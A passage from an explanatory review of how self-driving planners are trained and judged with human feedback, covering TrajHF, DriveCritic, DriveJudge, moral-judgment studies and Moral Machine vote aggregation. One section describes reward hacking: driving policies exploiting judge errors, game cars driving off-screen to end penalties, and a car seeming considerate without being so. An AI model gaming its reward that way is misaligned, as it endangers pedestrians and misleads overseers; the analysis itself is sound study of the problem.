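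*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the experts' scores to choose between plans. The model produces 64 candidate plans, examines the parts of the camera images that each plan's path crosses, and ranks the plans with a network trained to predict their RFS. It scored 8.10 on the clips with pedestrians, compared with 7.95 for Poutine and 7.59 for AutoVLA.

Seo and Joa also provide a better test of what the experts' scores add, because they compared several methods on one underlying model. On 358 scored frames held out of training, the unchanged model reached 8.236 and the version with their controller reached 8.303, a gain of 0.067 that is close to Poutine's. When they fine-tuned the part of the model that produces the trajectory, the score fell to 8.191. So far, direct training on expert scores has moved the RFS by less than a tenth of a point in either direction, though each team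 had at most a few hundred examples.

Rowe and colleagues report that the cars' actual drives in the validation clips have an average RFS of 8.13. The best models now score about as well. But Waymo's test is open-loop, so a model makes one plan and never has to drive it. If the model plans to brake a little late, for example, it doesn't have to respond to a pedestrian who steps back as a result.

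### One driver's taste

Waymo's experts apply the same criteria to every drive. But in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present TrajHF, a method that tunes a planner to a chosen driving style. They argue that ordinary driving data mixes many people's styles, so a planner that imitates all of it mostly learns the most common one. Their main example of a different style is aggressive driving, such as turning left across oncoming traffic or overtaking with less hesitation.

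The method starts with a planner that has already learned to drive from general data. Engineers collect drives in the style they want, and the planner produces several trajectories for each scene. The reward is roughly

reward = −(w₁ × average distance from the chosen drive + w₂ × distance from it at the end)

where w₁ and w₂ set how much each distance counts. As with Poutine, the algorithm reinforces the trajectories that do better than the rest of their group. A second part of the training keeps the planner close to its original behaviour, so that it doesn't forget how to drive. Li and colleagues report that the tuned planner drove more aggressively while it still met basic planning constraints.

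People affect the reward only by choosing which drives count as examples of the style. If the drivers in those examples tend to go past waiting pedestrians, the planner gets a lower reward for stopping. In the example above, after five seconds a car that stops is 27.5 m behind one that drives on, and the reward counts all of that distance as error.

TrajHF shows that human feedback can teach a car one person's taste as easily as a shared norm. The mathematics is the same for both, but it matters whose drives or opinions the engineers collect. A passenger can choose how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road, but whether it stops at a crossing also affects the pedestrian, who had no part in choosing its driving style.

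Fewer passengers may want aggressive cars than the example suggests, since students in Basu and colleagues' simulator study preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. Engineers could also let passengers choose only among drives that obey fixed rules, as Karagulle and colleagues did. That would protect a waiting pedestrian only if the rules required the car to stop, and traffic law does not always require this.

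### DriveCritic

Waymo's experts can score only a limited number of drives, but a training run may produce millions. Written rules can score them all but often give good driving low scores. NAVSIM's rule-based score, EPDMS, combines collisions, lane-keeping, progress, comfort and other measures. Its lane-keeping rule gives a car 0 if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it moved over to pass a stopped vehicle.

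In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge such cases. They collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories, each with a recorded human drive and an alternative from a fixed list. In the first type of pair, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the second, the human drove more slowly than the alternative, and both had perfect scores on everything except progress.

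The preference labels came from three sources:

- For the 1,166 test pairs, the paper's main author chose the better drive in each and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge.
- For training pairs of the first type, Song and colleagues assumed that the human drive was better, because the annotator had preferred it in 92% of such test pairs.
- For training pairs of the second type, the language model GPT-5 chose. It had agreed with the annotator on 82% of such test pairs.

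DriveCritic therefore learned from an assumption and from another AI model's judgments, and one person supplied the standard for its test. By comparison, each of Motional's pairs received about 24 votes.

After supervised training and reinforcement learning, DriveCritic agreed with the annotator on 76% of the test pairs. The annotator preferred the human drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%, so always picking the human drive would have scored slightly higher. DriveCritic could not do this because nothing marked which drive was human, and the method would be useless for comparing two machine-generated plans. Still, 76% is modest for a test that excluded the most ambiguous cases.

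### DriveJudge

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave the vision-language model a smaller job. It looks at the scene and selects which of seven rules are relevant. Ordinary code then measures how well the drive obeys each of these, which avoids relying on the model to estimate distances. The final score is a weighted average of the selected rules:

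score = Σ(g × w × s) / Σ(g × w)

For each rule, s is the measured compliance from 0 to 1, w is the rule's weight, and g is 1 if the model selects the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

To train the model, Sun and colleagues searched for human drives that scored badly under the rules. They showed people the clips and asked whether the driving was reasonable in that situation. This produced labels for 33,577 two-second windows, with the driving labeled unreasonable in about 15% of them. If people called a drive reasonable but it scored badly on a rule, the researchers marked that rule as irrelevant there. They marked the rule as relevant in every other case. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its scores put two drives in the same order as the preference label.

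On 1,083 test windows, a randomly chosen reasonable drive would score higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one about 79% of the time under DriveJudge, compared with 58% under EPDMS. At its best threshold, DriveJudge classified 84% of the windows correctly, while calling every drive reasonable would have been correct for about 77%.

At the crossing, DriveJudge can correct only one kind of mistake. Suppose four rules have equal weight.

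| Rule | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 1 | 1 |
| Lane-keeping | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 0.2 | 1 |
| Score with all four rules | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Score without the progress rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model detects that the car is stopping for somebody, it can drop the progress rule so that the delay doesn't lower the score. But it can't penalise the other car for driving on. DriveJudge's seven rules cover safety, lanes, direction, progress and comfort, and none requires a car to give way to a waiting pedestrian. A drive that complies with all seven gets a perfect score whichever rules the model selects. Raters' votes exposed a similar gap in Motional's 14 rules, but DriveJudge's training can't add a missing rule because it can only turn existing ones on and off.

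DriveJudge gave all eight current planners that Sun and colleagues tested higher scores than EPDMS did, with the best one getting 0.924 instead of 0.865. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid rules undervalue modern planners. They may be right, but the higher scores could also come from DriveJudge's design, because leaving out a rule on which a planner does badly always raises its average.

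### What goes missing with the ambiguous pairs

Sun and colleagues also compared the two judges on DriveCritic's test pairs, after removing further pairs without a clear preference. On the remaining 862 pairs, DriveJudge chose the preferred drive 82.8% of the time and DriveCritic 76.3%.

Removing hard cases raises accuracy even if the judge stays the same. In the Reasonable Crowd results, the random forest matched the crowd's verdict on 82.3% of all pairs. Without the pairs where the winning drive got less than 70% of the votes, it would have matched 87.0%.

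The removal may also have changed what the test measures. Every pair contains the recorded human drive, so a measure of distance from the human drive should always pick it. This measure was right for 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.5%). The human drive had won 912 of the original 1,166 pairs. If the labels stayed the same, it had won all 304 of the removed pairs, which is also the number of pairs of the second type that the slower, human drive had won.

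If those were the pairs Sun and colleagues removed, the faster drive wins every remaining pair of the second type. A judge that always preferred more progress would get all of them right, so the test would no longer show whether a judge can recognise when slowing down is right.

Ambiguous pairs also carry information about norms. When raters split evenly over whether a car should stop or slow down, either may be acceptable, or different groups may want different things. A judge trained only on clear preferences has no examples of ties. It may rate one option well above the other, and a policy trained on those scores would learn a strong preference that people don't share. Engineers could keep these pairs and train the judge to predict the share of votes for each drive, but they would need several raters per pair.

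### How a policy can exploit a judge

Tests of a judge's accuracy use plans that the model being trained did not produce. When the judge's score becomes a reward, the learning algorithm searches for the plans that score highest, including those the judge overrates.

A judge that makes few errors can still often select a bad plan when it chooses the best of many. Suppose a planner proposes 64 plans per scene, 60 of them bad, and the judge wrongly scores 1 in 100 bad plans above every good one. The chance that a bad plan gets the top score is then 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it trains the planner to produce more plans like the ones the judge overrated.

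The automated judges make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. In one example from Sun and colleagues, DriveCritic missed a vehicle blocking the road ahead and wrongly judged that both drives kept to their lanes. A policy could also learn to exploit situations in which DriveJudge drops a rule, for example by staying close to roadworks, where the judge tends to ignore lane-keeping. Since DriveJudge's score is an average, a collision lowers it but doesn't set it to zero, unless the collision rule has an overwhelming weight.

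Evidence from driving is still indirect. Sun and colleagues have not yet used DriveJudge as a reward, or tested it in a setting where the car's actions affect what happens next. The cars in the Warwick game exploited a flawed reward by driving off the screen to end their penalties, but a person had written that reward. A milder warning comes from Seo and Joa, whose controller's score on new frames peaked at 8.303 in the second round of training, then fell slightly to 8.292 in the third and 8.278 in the fourth. The controller may have begun to overfit the 120 training frames, although differences this small could also be chance.

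One safeguard is a second judge that plays no part in training. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studies such judges for driving policies that keep updating themselves, where a bad update has to be undone. Its tests with a real car also illustrate that comparing two drives may not show whether either was good. On the main route, a version trained with reinforcement learning got further than an imitation-trained version in all six pairs of drives, averaging 51.6 m before the safety driver stopped it, compared with 41.2 m. A judge that only picked the better drive of each pair could have approved the update each time, but neither version completed the route, and both planned paths that veered towards the inner kerb.

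## What sways people when they judge everyday driving

A car that learns from ratings of its driving also learns from whatever else influenced the raters. If people rate a drive lower because of an accident the car couldn't have prevented, or because they dislike the person inside it, those reactions become part of the reward. A research group at North Carolina State University has tried to measure such influences with stories about ordinary driving. Its two sets of results conflict even on whether obeying a traffic rule makes people rate a driver higher.

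### Character, rules and outcome

The group uses the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which holds that people judge an action by combining three things: the character and intentions of the person who did it (the agent), whether the act follows the rules (the deed), and how it turned out (the consequence). In moral philosophy, virtue ethics puts character first, deontology puts duties and rules first, and consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, puts outcomes first.

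Suppose a human driver reaches the crossing in Germany, where the driver must let the waiting pedestrian cross.

| Component | In the driver's favour | Against the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Is taking an injured passenger to hospital | Is showing off to friends |
| Deed | Stops | Drives on |
| Consequence | Nobody is hurt | The car behind runs into the driver's bumper |

The verdict is easy when all three components are good or all three are bad. If the driver with the injured passenger drives on and nobody is hurt, it depends on how much each component counts. In the simplest form,

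judgement = starting score + a × A + d × D + c × C

where A, D and C are 1 for a good agent, deed or consequence and 0 for a bad one, and a, d and c are the points each is worth. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, suggest building similar settings into AVs, with a value between 0 and 1 for each component and a weight to go with it. Engineers could estimate the weights from ratings, but the weights would have to stay roughly the same when the raters or the stories change.

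### Philosophers and a yellow light

Pflanzer and colleagues were the first to test the model on traffic. They recruited 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, and each read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school when the light turns yellow. The parent stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident.

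Each story had eight versions, one for every combination of agent, deed and consequence. Each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of every story. They rated how acceptable the driver's action was from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely), once for themselves and once for society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

Obeying the rule raised the rating by 2.73 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.08. The rule accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings, character for 5.1% and the outcome for 3.8%. The rule's effect is medium by the usual conventions, and the other two are small.

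The components also influenced one another. These are the average ratings for the yellow-light story.

| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Stopping at the yellow light instead of speeding up raised the caring parent's score by 3.2 points, but the abusive parent's by only 1.8. An abusive parent who stopped scored about the same as a caring parent who sped up, even though being a caring parent doesn't make speeding up any safer.

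The researchers' statistical model explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the yellow-light story but only about 8% for the cat story, a result that was not statistically significant. They dropped the cat story and repeated the analysis with the yellow-light story alone, so their conclusions rest largely on that one scenario.

### The same stories in text and on video

The group published a larger test, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. They recruited ethicists from a list of people who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Of the 457 whose answers they kept, 231 read slightly adapted versions of the same two stories, and 226 watched them as computer-generated clips. Each person again judged one version of each story.

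Cecchini and colleagues ran a second study with 146 students, who watched clips projected all around them by eight projectors. The table shows how many points each component added to the ratings when it was good instead of bad.

| Raters and medium | Good character | Obeying the rule | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pflanzer and colleagues: philosophers, text | +2.1 | +2.73 | +1.08 |
| Cecchini and colleagues: ethicists, text | +1.06 | −1.37 | +1.97 |
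| Ethicists, video | +3.72 | +1.66 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Students, surround video, personal rating | +3.27 | +0.88 | +0.73 |
| Students, surround video, social rating | +2.83 | +0.90 | +0.83 |

Character had the largest effect on the ethicists as a whole, at 2.39 points. Whether the driver obeyed traffic rules mattered a good deal in both groups, but in opposite directions, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The combined effect was 0.14 points and not significant. A Bayesian analysis of the combined data, which compares how well two models account for the data, favoured the model with no rule effect by almost 13 to 1.

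Suppose, as a rough illustration, that these effects also apply at the German crossing and can be added together. If driving on without incident scores 0, stopping scores as follows.

| Weights taken from | Stop, nobody hurt | Stop, and the car behind bumps into it |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text | +2.73 | +1.65 |
| Ethicists, text | −1.37 | −3.34 |
| Ethicists, video | +1.66 | +1.53 |

A car trained with a reward function fitted to the ethicists' ratings of text would learn to drive past the pedestrian even when stopping was perfectly safe. If the function were fitted to their ratings of video instead, it would give the bump little weight, and the car would learn to stop.

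Cecchini and colleagues admit they have no compelling explanation for the reversal. Readers may have paid less attention to the violation than to the rest of the story, regarded rolling past a stop sign as a mere breach of convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it. But all three explanations should also have applied to the philosophers, who read nearly the same text a year earlier and preferred the law-abiding driver by 2.73 points. A mistake in labelling the versions could also reverse an effect, so somebody should repeat the experiment before engineers rely on either result.

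Collisions had a weak effect on video, perhaps because the striking scenes of cruelty or kindness that opened the clips distracted viewers from a minor accident at the end. Viewers also have to work out what a dented car means for the family, whereas readers can be told that the child missed school.

The researchers' data cleaning may have enlarged some effects. They removed people whose answers hardly varied, assuming these people weren't paying attention. Some may have been careless, but this rule would also have removed a philosopher who found both drivers completely acceptable and gave 10 each time.

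### Personal and social acceptability

Each student judged 15 clips drawn from five stories. Besides the traffic light and the cat, these involved a cow on the road, an ambulance on a narrow mountain road and a fire marshal at a riot. As before, the students gave every driver one rating for themselves and one for society.

The students' personal ratings averaged 5.69 and their social ratings 5.18. The ethicists' two ratings had been almost interchangeable, with a correlation above 0.88, but the students' were only moderately related, so Cecchini and colleagues analysed them separately. Character affected the students' personal ratings more than their social ones, while the rule and the outcome affected both about equally.

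A half-point difference in ratings can change what a car learns if engineers use a cut-off, as researchers did with the shopping-mall robot. If the cut-off for drives past a waiting pedestrian were 5.5, and students rated those drives the same as the average clip, driving on would count as acceptable under the personal ratings but not the social ones.

It isn't clear which rating a car should learn from. Social norms are shared, which is a reason to use the ratings of what is "acceptable for society". But students may have taken that phrase to mean either that most people would accept the act or that the act is good for society. Krupka and Weber avoided this ambiguity by paying participants for matching the most common answer.

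### Raters and bad luck

Two drivers may take the same risk and get different ratings because only one has an accident. Philosophers call this moral luck. Pflanzer and colleagues regard it as an important limitation of their experiment, since an AV has to choose before it knows what will happen. They argue that raters should judge the consequences a driver could expect rather than the actual outcome.

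Suppose a car brakes late for pedestrians, and the driver behind hits it once in every 100 stops. If engineers collect ratings of 20 such stops, there is an 82% chance that none includes a collision, and late braking will look harmless. If one does include a collision, and raters lower its score by 1.97 points, as ethicists did when rating text descriptions, the average falls by about 0.1. The engineers' view of late braking therefore depends on which clips they happened to pick.

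Over thousands of clips, luck averages out, so the average penalty for the risk is 1% of 1.97, or about 0.02 points. That would be fair if 1.97 points reflected how bad a collision is compared with, say, a slow journey. The experiments provide no evidence that it does, and on video the penalty was close to zero.

Researchers could stop the clip at the moment of decision, so that raters don't see the outcome. Raters would then have to estimate the risk themselves, and they may be bad at it. Waymo's experts can see what happened next, so the outcome may bias their judgment of the decision.

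Another option is to tell raters the risk in the question. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with 1,638 people about AVs in critical situations. They asked which behaviour was acceptable when people knew only the probability of each outcome, or did not know even that, and how people judged an AV after it had harmed someone. Participants tended to prefer default actions. Telling raters the odds may therefore reduce the influence of luck without leading them to choose the least risky action.

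People judging a stranger's driving also tend to blame the driver for what the situation caused, according to research cited by Pflanzer and colleagues. If a parked van hides a pedestrian until the last second, the car has to brake hard, and a rater who didn't notice the van may think the driving was careless.

### A car without a character

The component with the largest effect in the 2026 experiments is the hardest to apply to a car, because an AV can't be, for example, an abusive parent. All the drivers in these stories were human, and people may not judge an AV by the same standard. In other experiments, a human driver and an AV made the same illegal manoeuvre to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving, and people blamed the AV more and trusted it less.

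Cecchini and colleagues suggest that driving style could take the place of character. People may judge a car to be aggressive or kind by how it accelerates and brakes and whether it gives way at intersections. The researchers say this idea needs testing in experiments where people take part in the drive before it becomes advice to engineers.

The idea is plausible, but Cecchini and colleagues' results don't support it directly. Before the driving began, viewers learned about the driver's character from how the driver treated a child or a dog. The researchers acknowledge that such strong cues may have exaggerated the effect of character compared with the rule and the outcome. Hard braking is a much weaker cue than cruelty to a child. It is also part of the driving itself, so a rater who dislikes it may be judging the action rather than the driver's character.

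If raters do infer character from a car's driving style, a policy could learn to seem considerate without being so. It could slow down gently as it approached a crossing, then go first, and still be rated as considerate. Raters might also judge the car by the company's reputation or by who is sitting inside. The learning algorithm can't change either of those, so their influence would appear as unexplained variation in the ratings or be mistaken for the effect of some driving feature that correlates with them.

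Intentions apply better to autonomous vehicles, since a robotaxi may well be taking an injured person to hospital. But observers at a crossing can't see that and would rate the drive as an ordinary trip. Researchers who want a norm for emergencies have to tell raters about the emergency.

### Do philosophers of different schools agree?

The philosophers' moral theories did not significantly change how much weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes in either experiment. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), the philosopher Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, argues that utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists "all reached the same conclusions", which "means we can generalize the findings" and use the technique to train AI. Cecchini and colleagues also think that such agreement makes it feasible to base an AV's decisions on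 shared ethical judgements.

Shared judgements would make aggregation easier, but the 2025 experiment's result is hard to interpret because of how it sorted philosophers into schools. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated how much character, duties and outcomes matter to them when they judge an action, and an algorithm grouped people with similar answers.

| Group | Philosophers | Character | Duties | Outcomes |
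|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtue ethicists" | 159 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| "Deontologists" | 37 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| "Utilitarians" | 78 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

The "virtue ethicists" rated duties as more important than the "deontologists" did, and outcomes as more important than the "utilitarians" did. They may simply have been people who tend to give high ratings. Because the groups may not have represented the schools well, and one had only 37 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the schools.

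The 2026 experiment compared each ethicist's answers with the other participants' and so produced three groups of almost equal size. It still found no significant difference, which is better evidence that theory matters little in such cases.

Individuals still disagreed, despite the lack of difference between schools. Pflanzer and colleagues report more variation within the schools than between them, so two utilitarians could disagree about the yellow light as much as a utilitarian and a deontologist. An engineer who trained a car on their ratings would still have to deal with that disagreement.

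The conclusions also did not generalise. The effect of obeying the rule in text differed by about four points on a ten-point scale between the two experiments, although both groups had training in philosophy and read almost the same stories. Ratings varied greatly with the year and the medium but little with the philosopher's theory.

Cecchini and colleagues also find it encouraging that results fit the ADC model better as the setting becomes more realistic, since all three components had the expected effect on students in the surround-video room. But these students were different people from the earlier participants and watched more clips and more stories, so the room may not explain the better fit. The philosophers in 2025 had shown the same three effects after reading plain text.

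One odd result among the students probably comes from the design. Those whom the researchers classed as deontologists rated rule-breaking drivers higher than law-abiding ones, by 0.39 points on the personal scale. The researchers had left out the clips in which everything was good or everything was bad. Among the remaining clips, two-thirds of the law-abiding drivers had a bad character and two-thirds of the rule-breakers had a good one. If the comparison averaged the clips without correcting for this, the students' overall preferences would give

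0.88 − (3.27 / 3) − (0.73 / 3) = −0.45

even though they preferred drivers who obeyed the rules. Engineers can make the same mistake with recorded drives. If the cars that stop at a crossing also tend to brake harshly, low ratings for harshness can look like low ratings for stopping.

### Why ordinary driving is a better test

Before these experiments, participants in most research on the morality of AVs answered questions about crashes the car could not avoid, as in the Moral Machine. Philosophers call such cases trolley problems, after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person.

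Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, writes in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* (The Conversation, 2018) that he had thought it was easy to decide how a car should approach a crosswalk. He was surprised that the question kept coming up in lab meetings. He came to believe that everyday crosswalks, turns and intersections raise harder and broader ethical problems than tragic dilemmas do.

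Part of the reason is scale. One driver who doesn't stop for a waiting pedestrian inconveniences one person. If each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's autumn recalls met ten waiting pedestrians a day, the same choice in their software would affect more than 16 million encounters a year. Even a small increase in risk would lead to injuries, and small delays would add up to years of lost time.

Himmelreich also doubts that crash dilemmas describe a situation a car is likely to face. The crash has to be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose whom it hits, and a car with that much control can often avoid the crash by braking or steering. The dilemmas also assume that the outcome of each action is known, whereas a car approaching a crossing has only probabilities. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, whose title uses the Greek word for practical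 wisdom, repeats several of these objections. It also stresses that a car on a public road needs rules that people can agree on politically, and that carmakers can't set the law aside as a philosopher can in a thought experiment.

A driving examiner sees a learner handle only a few situations and presumes that the learner's common sense will cover the rest. De Freitas and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that people don't presume this of AVs and probably shouldn't. On that view, an AV that has stopped correctly at one crossing has not shown what it would do when the pedestrian is looking at a phone, so a tester would have to check.

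Ratings of everyday stops may also be a poor guide to what people would want in an emergency. Nobody was seriously hurt in the stories about the school run and the vet, and Pflanzer and colleagues cite earlier research outside traffic in which the three components had different effects when the stakes were high. Engineers still have to program a response to unavoidable crashes, however rare.

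## Letting the public vote on unavoidable crashes

If an AV's brakes fail in front of an occupied crossing, it can only choose its path. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put such situations on the Moral Machine website and asked visitors what the car should do. Some of the researchers then helped design a system that would let a car choose its path by a kind of public vote.

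### The Moral Machine

Each dilemma shows two pictures. In one example, the car either stays on course and kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerves and kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer, and there is no third option.

A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random. The other 12 test the effects of gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

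*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, almost a thousand times as many judgements as Motional collected. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared young characters roughly three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people who were crossing legally. Their preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

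Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. This produced three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Demographic differences within countries were smaller. Men and women, rich and poor, and conservatives and progressives all leaned the same way on each of the nine preferences.

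The users chose to take part, so they don't represent the public. Most were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population, the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. Participation ranged from 101 people in one country to 448,125 in another, so counting every user equally gives the second country over 4,000 times the influence of the first.

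### From 1.3 million voters to one

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 people. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The software describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many victims of each of 20 types there are, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.
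2. **Model each voter.** The software gives each of the 23 features a weight, as Sadigh and colleagues did with features of driving, and looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.
3. **Summarise the voters.** The software averages everyone's weights, feature by feature, to get a single model.
4. **Choose.** When a dilemma arises, the car scores its options with the averaged weights and takes the one with the highest score.

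The second step resembles the Bradley–Terry method but uses a bell curve:

probability of preferring A = Φ(A's score − B's score)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of 0 into a 50% chance, a lead of 1 into 84% and a lead of 2 into 98%. The third step saves time, because a car with failing brakes can't wait to run 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the car to use the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law did not determine what to do.

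The second step has little data for each voter. Voters made 14 comparisons each on average, and many different sets of 23 weights can fit 14 answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this step on simulated voters, using only ten features. Models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 comparisons did so 92.4% of the time. They couldn't run the same test on the real voters because nobody knows those voters' full preferences. Averaging over a million people should cancel much of the random error in the individual models, but not errors that the models share.

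### Borda count and swap-dominance

With three or more options, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Plurality voting picks the option with the most first places. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, and picks the option with the most points. Suppose a car can go straight, left or right, and 100 people in each of two towns rank these options.

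| Ranking, best first | Voters in Town A | Voters in Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, left, right | 30 | 45 |
| Straight, right, left | 20 | 0 |
| Left, straight, right | 20 | 0 |
| Left, right, straight | 12 | 15 |
| Right, straight, left | 12 | 0 |
| Right, left, straight | 6 | 40 |
| **First places (straight / left / right)** | 50 / 32 / 18 | 45 / 15 / 40 |
| **Borda points (straight / left / right)** | 132 / 100 / 68 | 90 / 115 / 95 |

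Straight wins under both rules in Town A. In Town B, straight wins under plurality voting, although 55 people rank it last, and left wins under the Borda count.

Noothigattu and colleagues identified a condition, swap-dominance, under which such conflicts disappear. Straight swap-dominates left if every ranking that puts straight above left has at least as many voters as the same ranking with the two exchanged. This is true of all three such rankings in Town A (30 voters against 20, 20 against 12, and 12 against 6), where straight also swap-dominates right. The condition fails in Town B, where nobody holds the ranking "straight, right, left" but 15 people hold "left, right, straight".

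If one option swap-dominates all the others, every voting rule that meets some basic fairness conditions will choose it or tie it for first. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this, and they prove that the highest-scoring option in their averaged model always swap-dominates the others. The car can therefore compare scores instead of holding a vote. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches the same winner with a simpler condition, under which one option beats another if a majority prefers it.

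However, the proof applies only to the averaged model, not to the individual voters. That model represents one typical voter with some random variation, so it can't reproduce a divided population like Town B's. The voting rules agree partly because the third step has already removed the disagreement among voters.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models. In 3,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's features, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging rarely changed the result, probably because most users had similar preferences. But the test assumed the individual models were correct, so it doesn't show how well the system predicts real people's choices or whether those choices are right.

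### How averaging treats a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied what averaging does when people disagree more deeply. They imagined a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group giving the same weights.

Suppose 60% of voters care only about the time a car loses at the crossing, and 40% care only about the pedestrian's unease. Averaging their weights gives 0.6 for time and 0.4 for unease. With the same hypothetical numbers as before, the options have the following penalties.

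| Action | Seconds lost | Unease | Averaged cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Slow down | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Drive on | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

The car drives on. The minority wins a dispute only if the difference in unease is more than 1.5 times the difference in seconds. If disputes of every kind are equally likely, as Feffer and colleagues assume, that happens in about 37% of them, slightly less than the minority's 40% share of the population.

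The minority does worse as the groups' views move apart. Feffer and colleagues measure how far apart the views are by the angle between the two sets of weights. It is 0° if the groups agree on everything, 90° if each cares only about something the other ignores, and 180° if they want exactly opposite things. For a 60/40 split, their model gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Choices they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
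|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are averages over many kinds of dispute. At a crossing, the same dispute recurs, and with the stakes in the first table, the minority would lose every time.

Voters can also gain by lying. In the example, the majority could pretend to like it when pedestrians feel uneasy and report a weight of about −0.67 on avoiding unease. Since 60% of −0.67 cancels 40% of 1, the weight on unease in the averaged model would be about zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do something like this. If both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

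To lie this way, voters must know how large each group is and how the averaging works. Moral Machine users only clicked on pictures, and few could have expected their answers to affect a real car. The danger would be greater if a company announced that a public poll would decide how its cars behave. People could then also try to vote several times, which *Classes of Aggregation Rules* lists as another problem to solve.

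Feffer and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- **Medians.** For each feature, the software takes the middle voter's weight instead of the average. A single voter can't gain by lying, but with two uniform groups the middle voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority never wins.
- **Random dictatorship.** The software picks one voter at random and follows that person's preferences. The minority wins 40% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. At a crossing, pedestrians also couldn't tell whose preferences an approaching car was following.
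- **Deliberation.** People discuss the question as well as voting on it. In the example, the majority might accept a three-second delay once they heard how frightening it is when a car drives on.

Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest summarising the voters in several models instead of one. That would keep opposing groups visible, but they leave open how a car should combine the models.

No method of counting votes can show whether the majority is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral judgements with a famous contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was very close and anyone could check it against the ox's true weight.

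### Objections to the dilemmas

Himmelreich's objection to treating outcomes as certain applies to the Moral Machine, where users knew exactly who would die. They also knew whether each person was, say, a doctor or a criminal, which a car could not know. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the design also distorts the answers, because asking people to choose between a doctor and a homeless person, with no other information about them, implies that these labels matter. Users can ignore the labels and follow some other rule, such as always staying on course, but they can't answer that status should never count.

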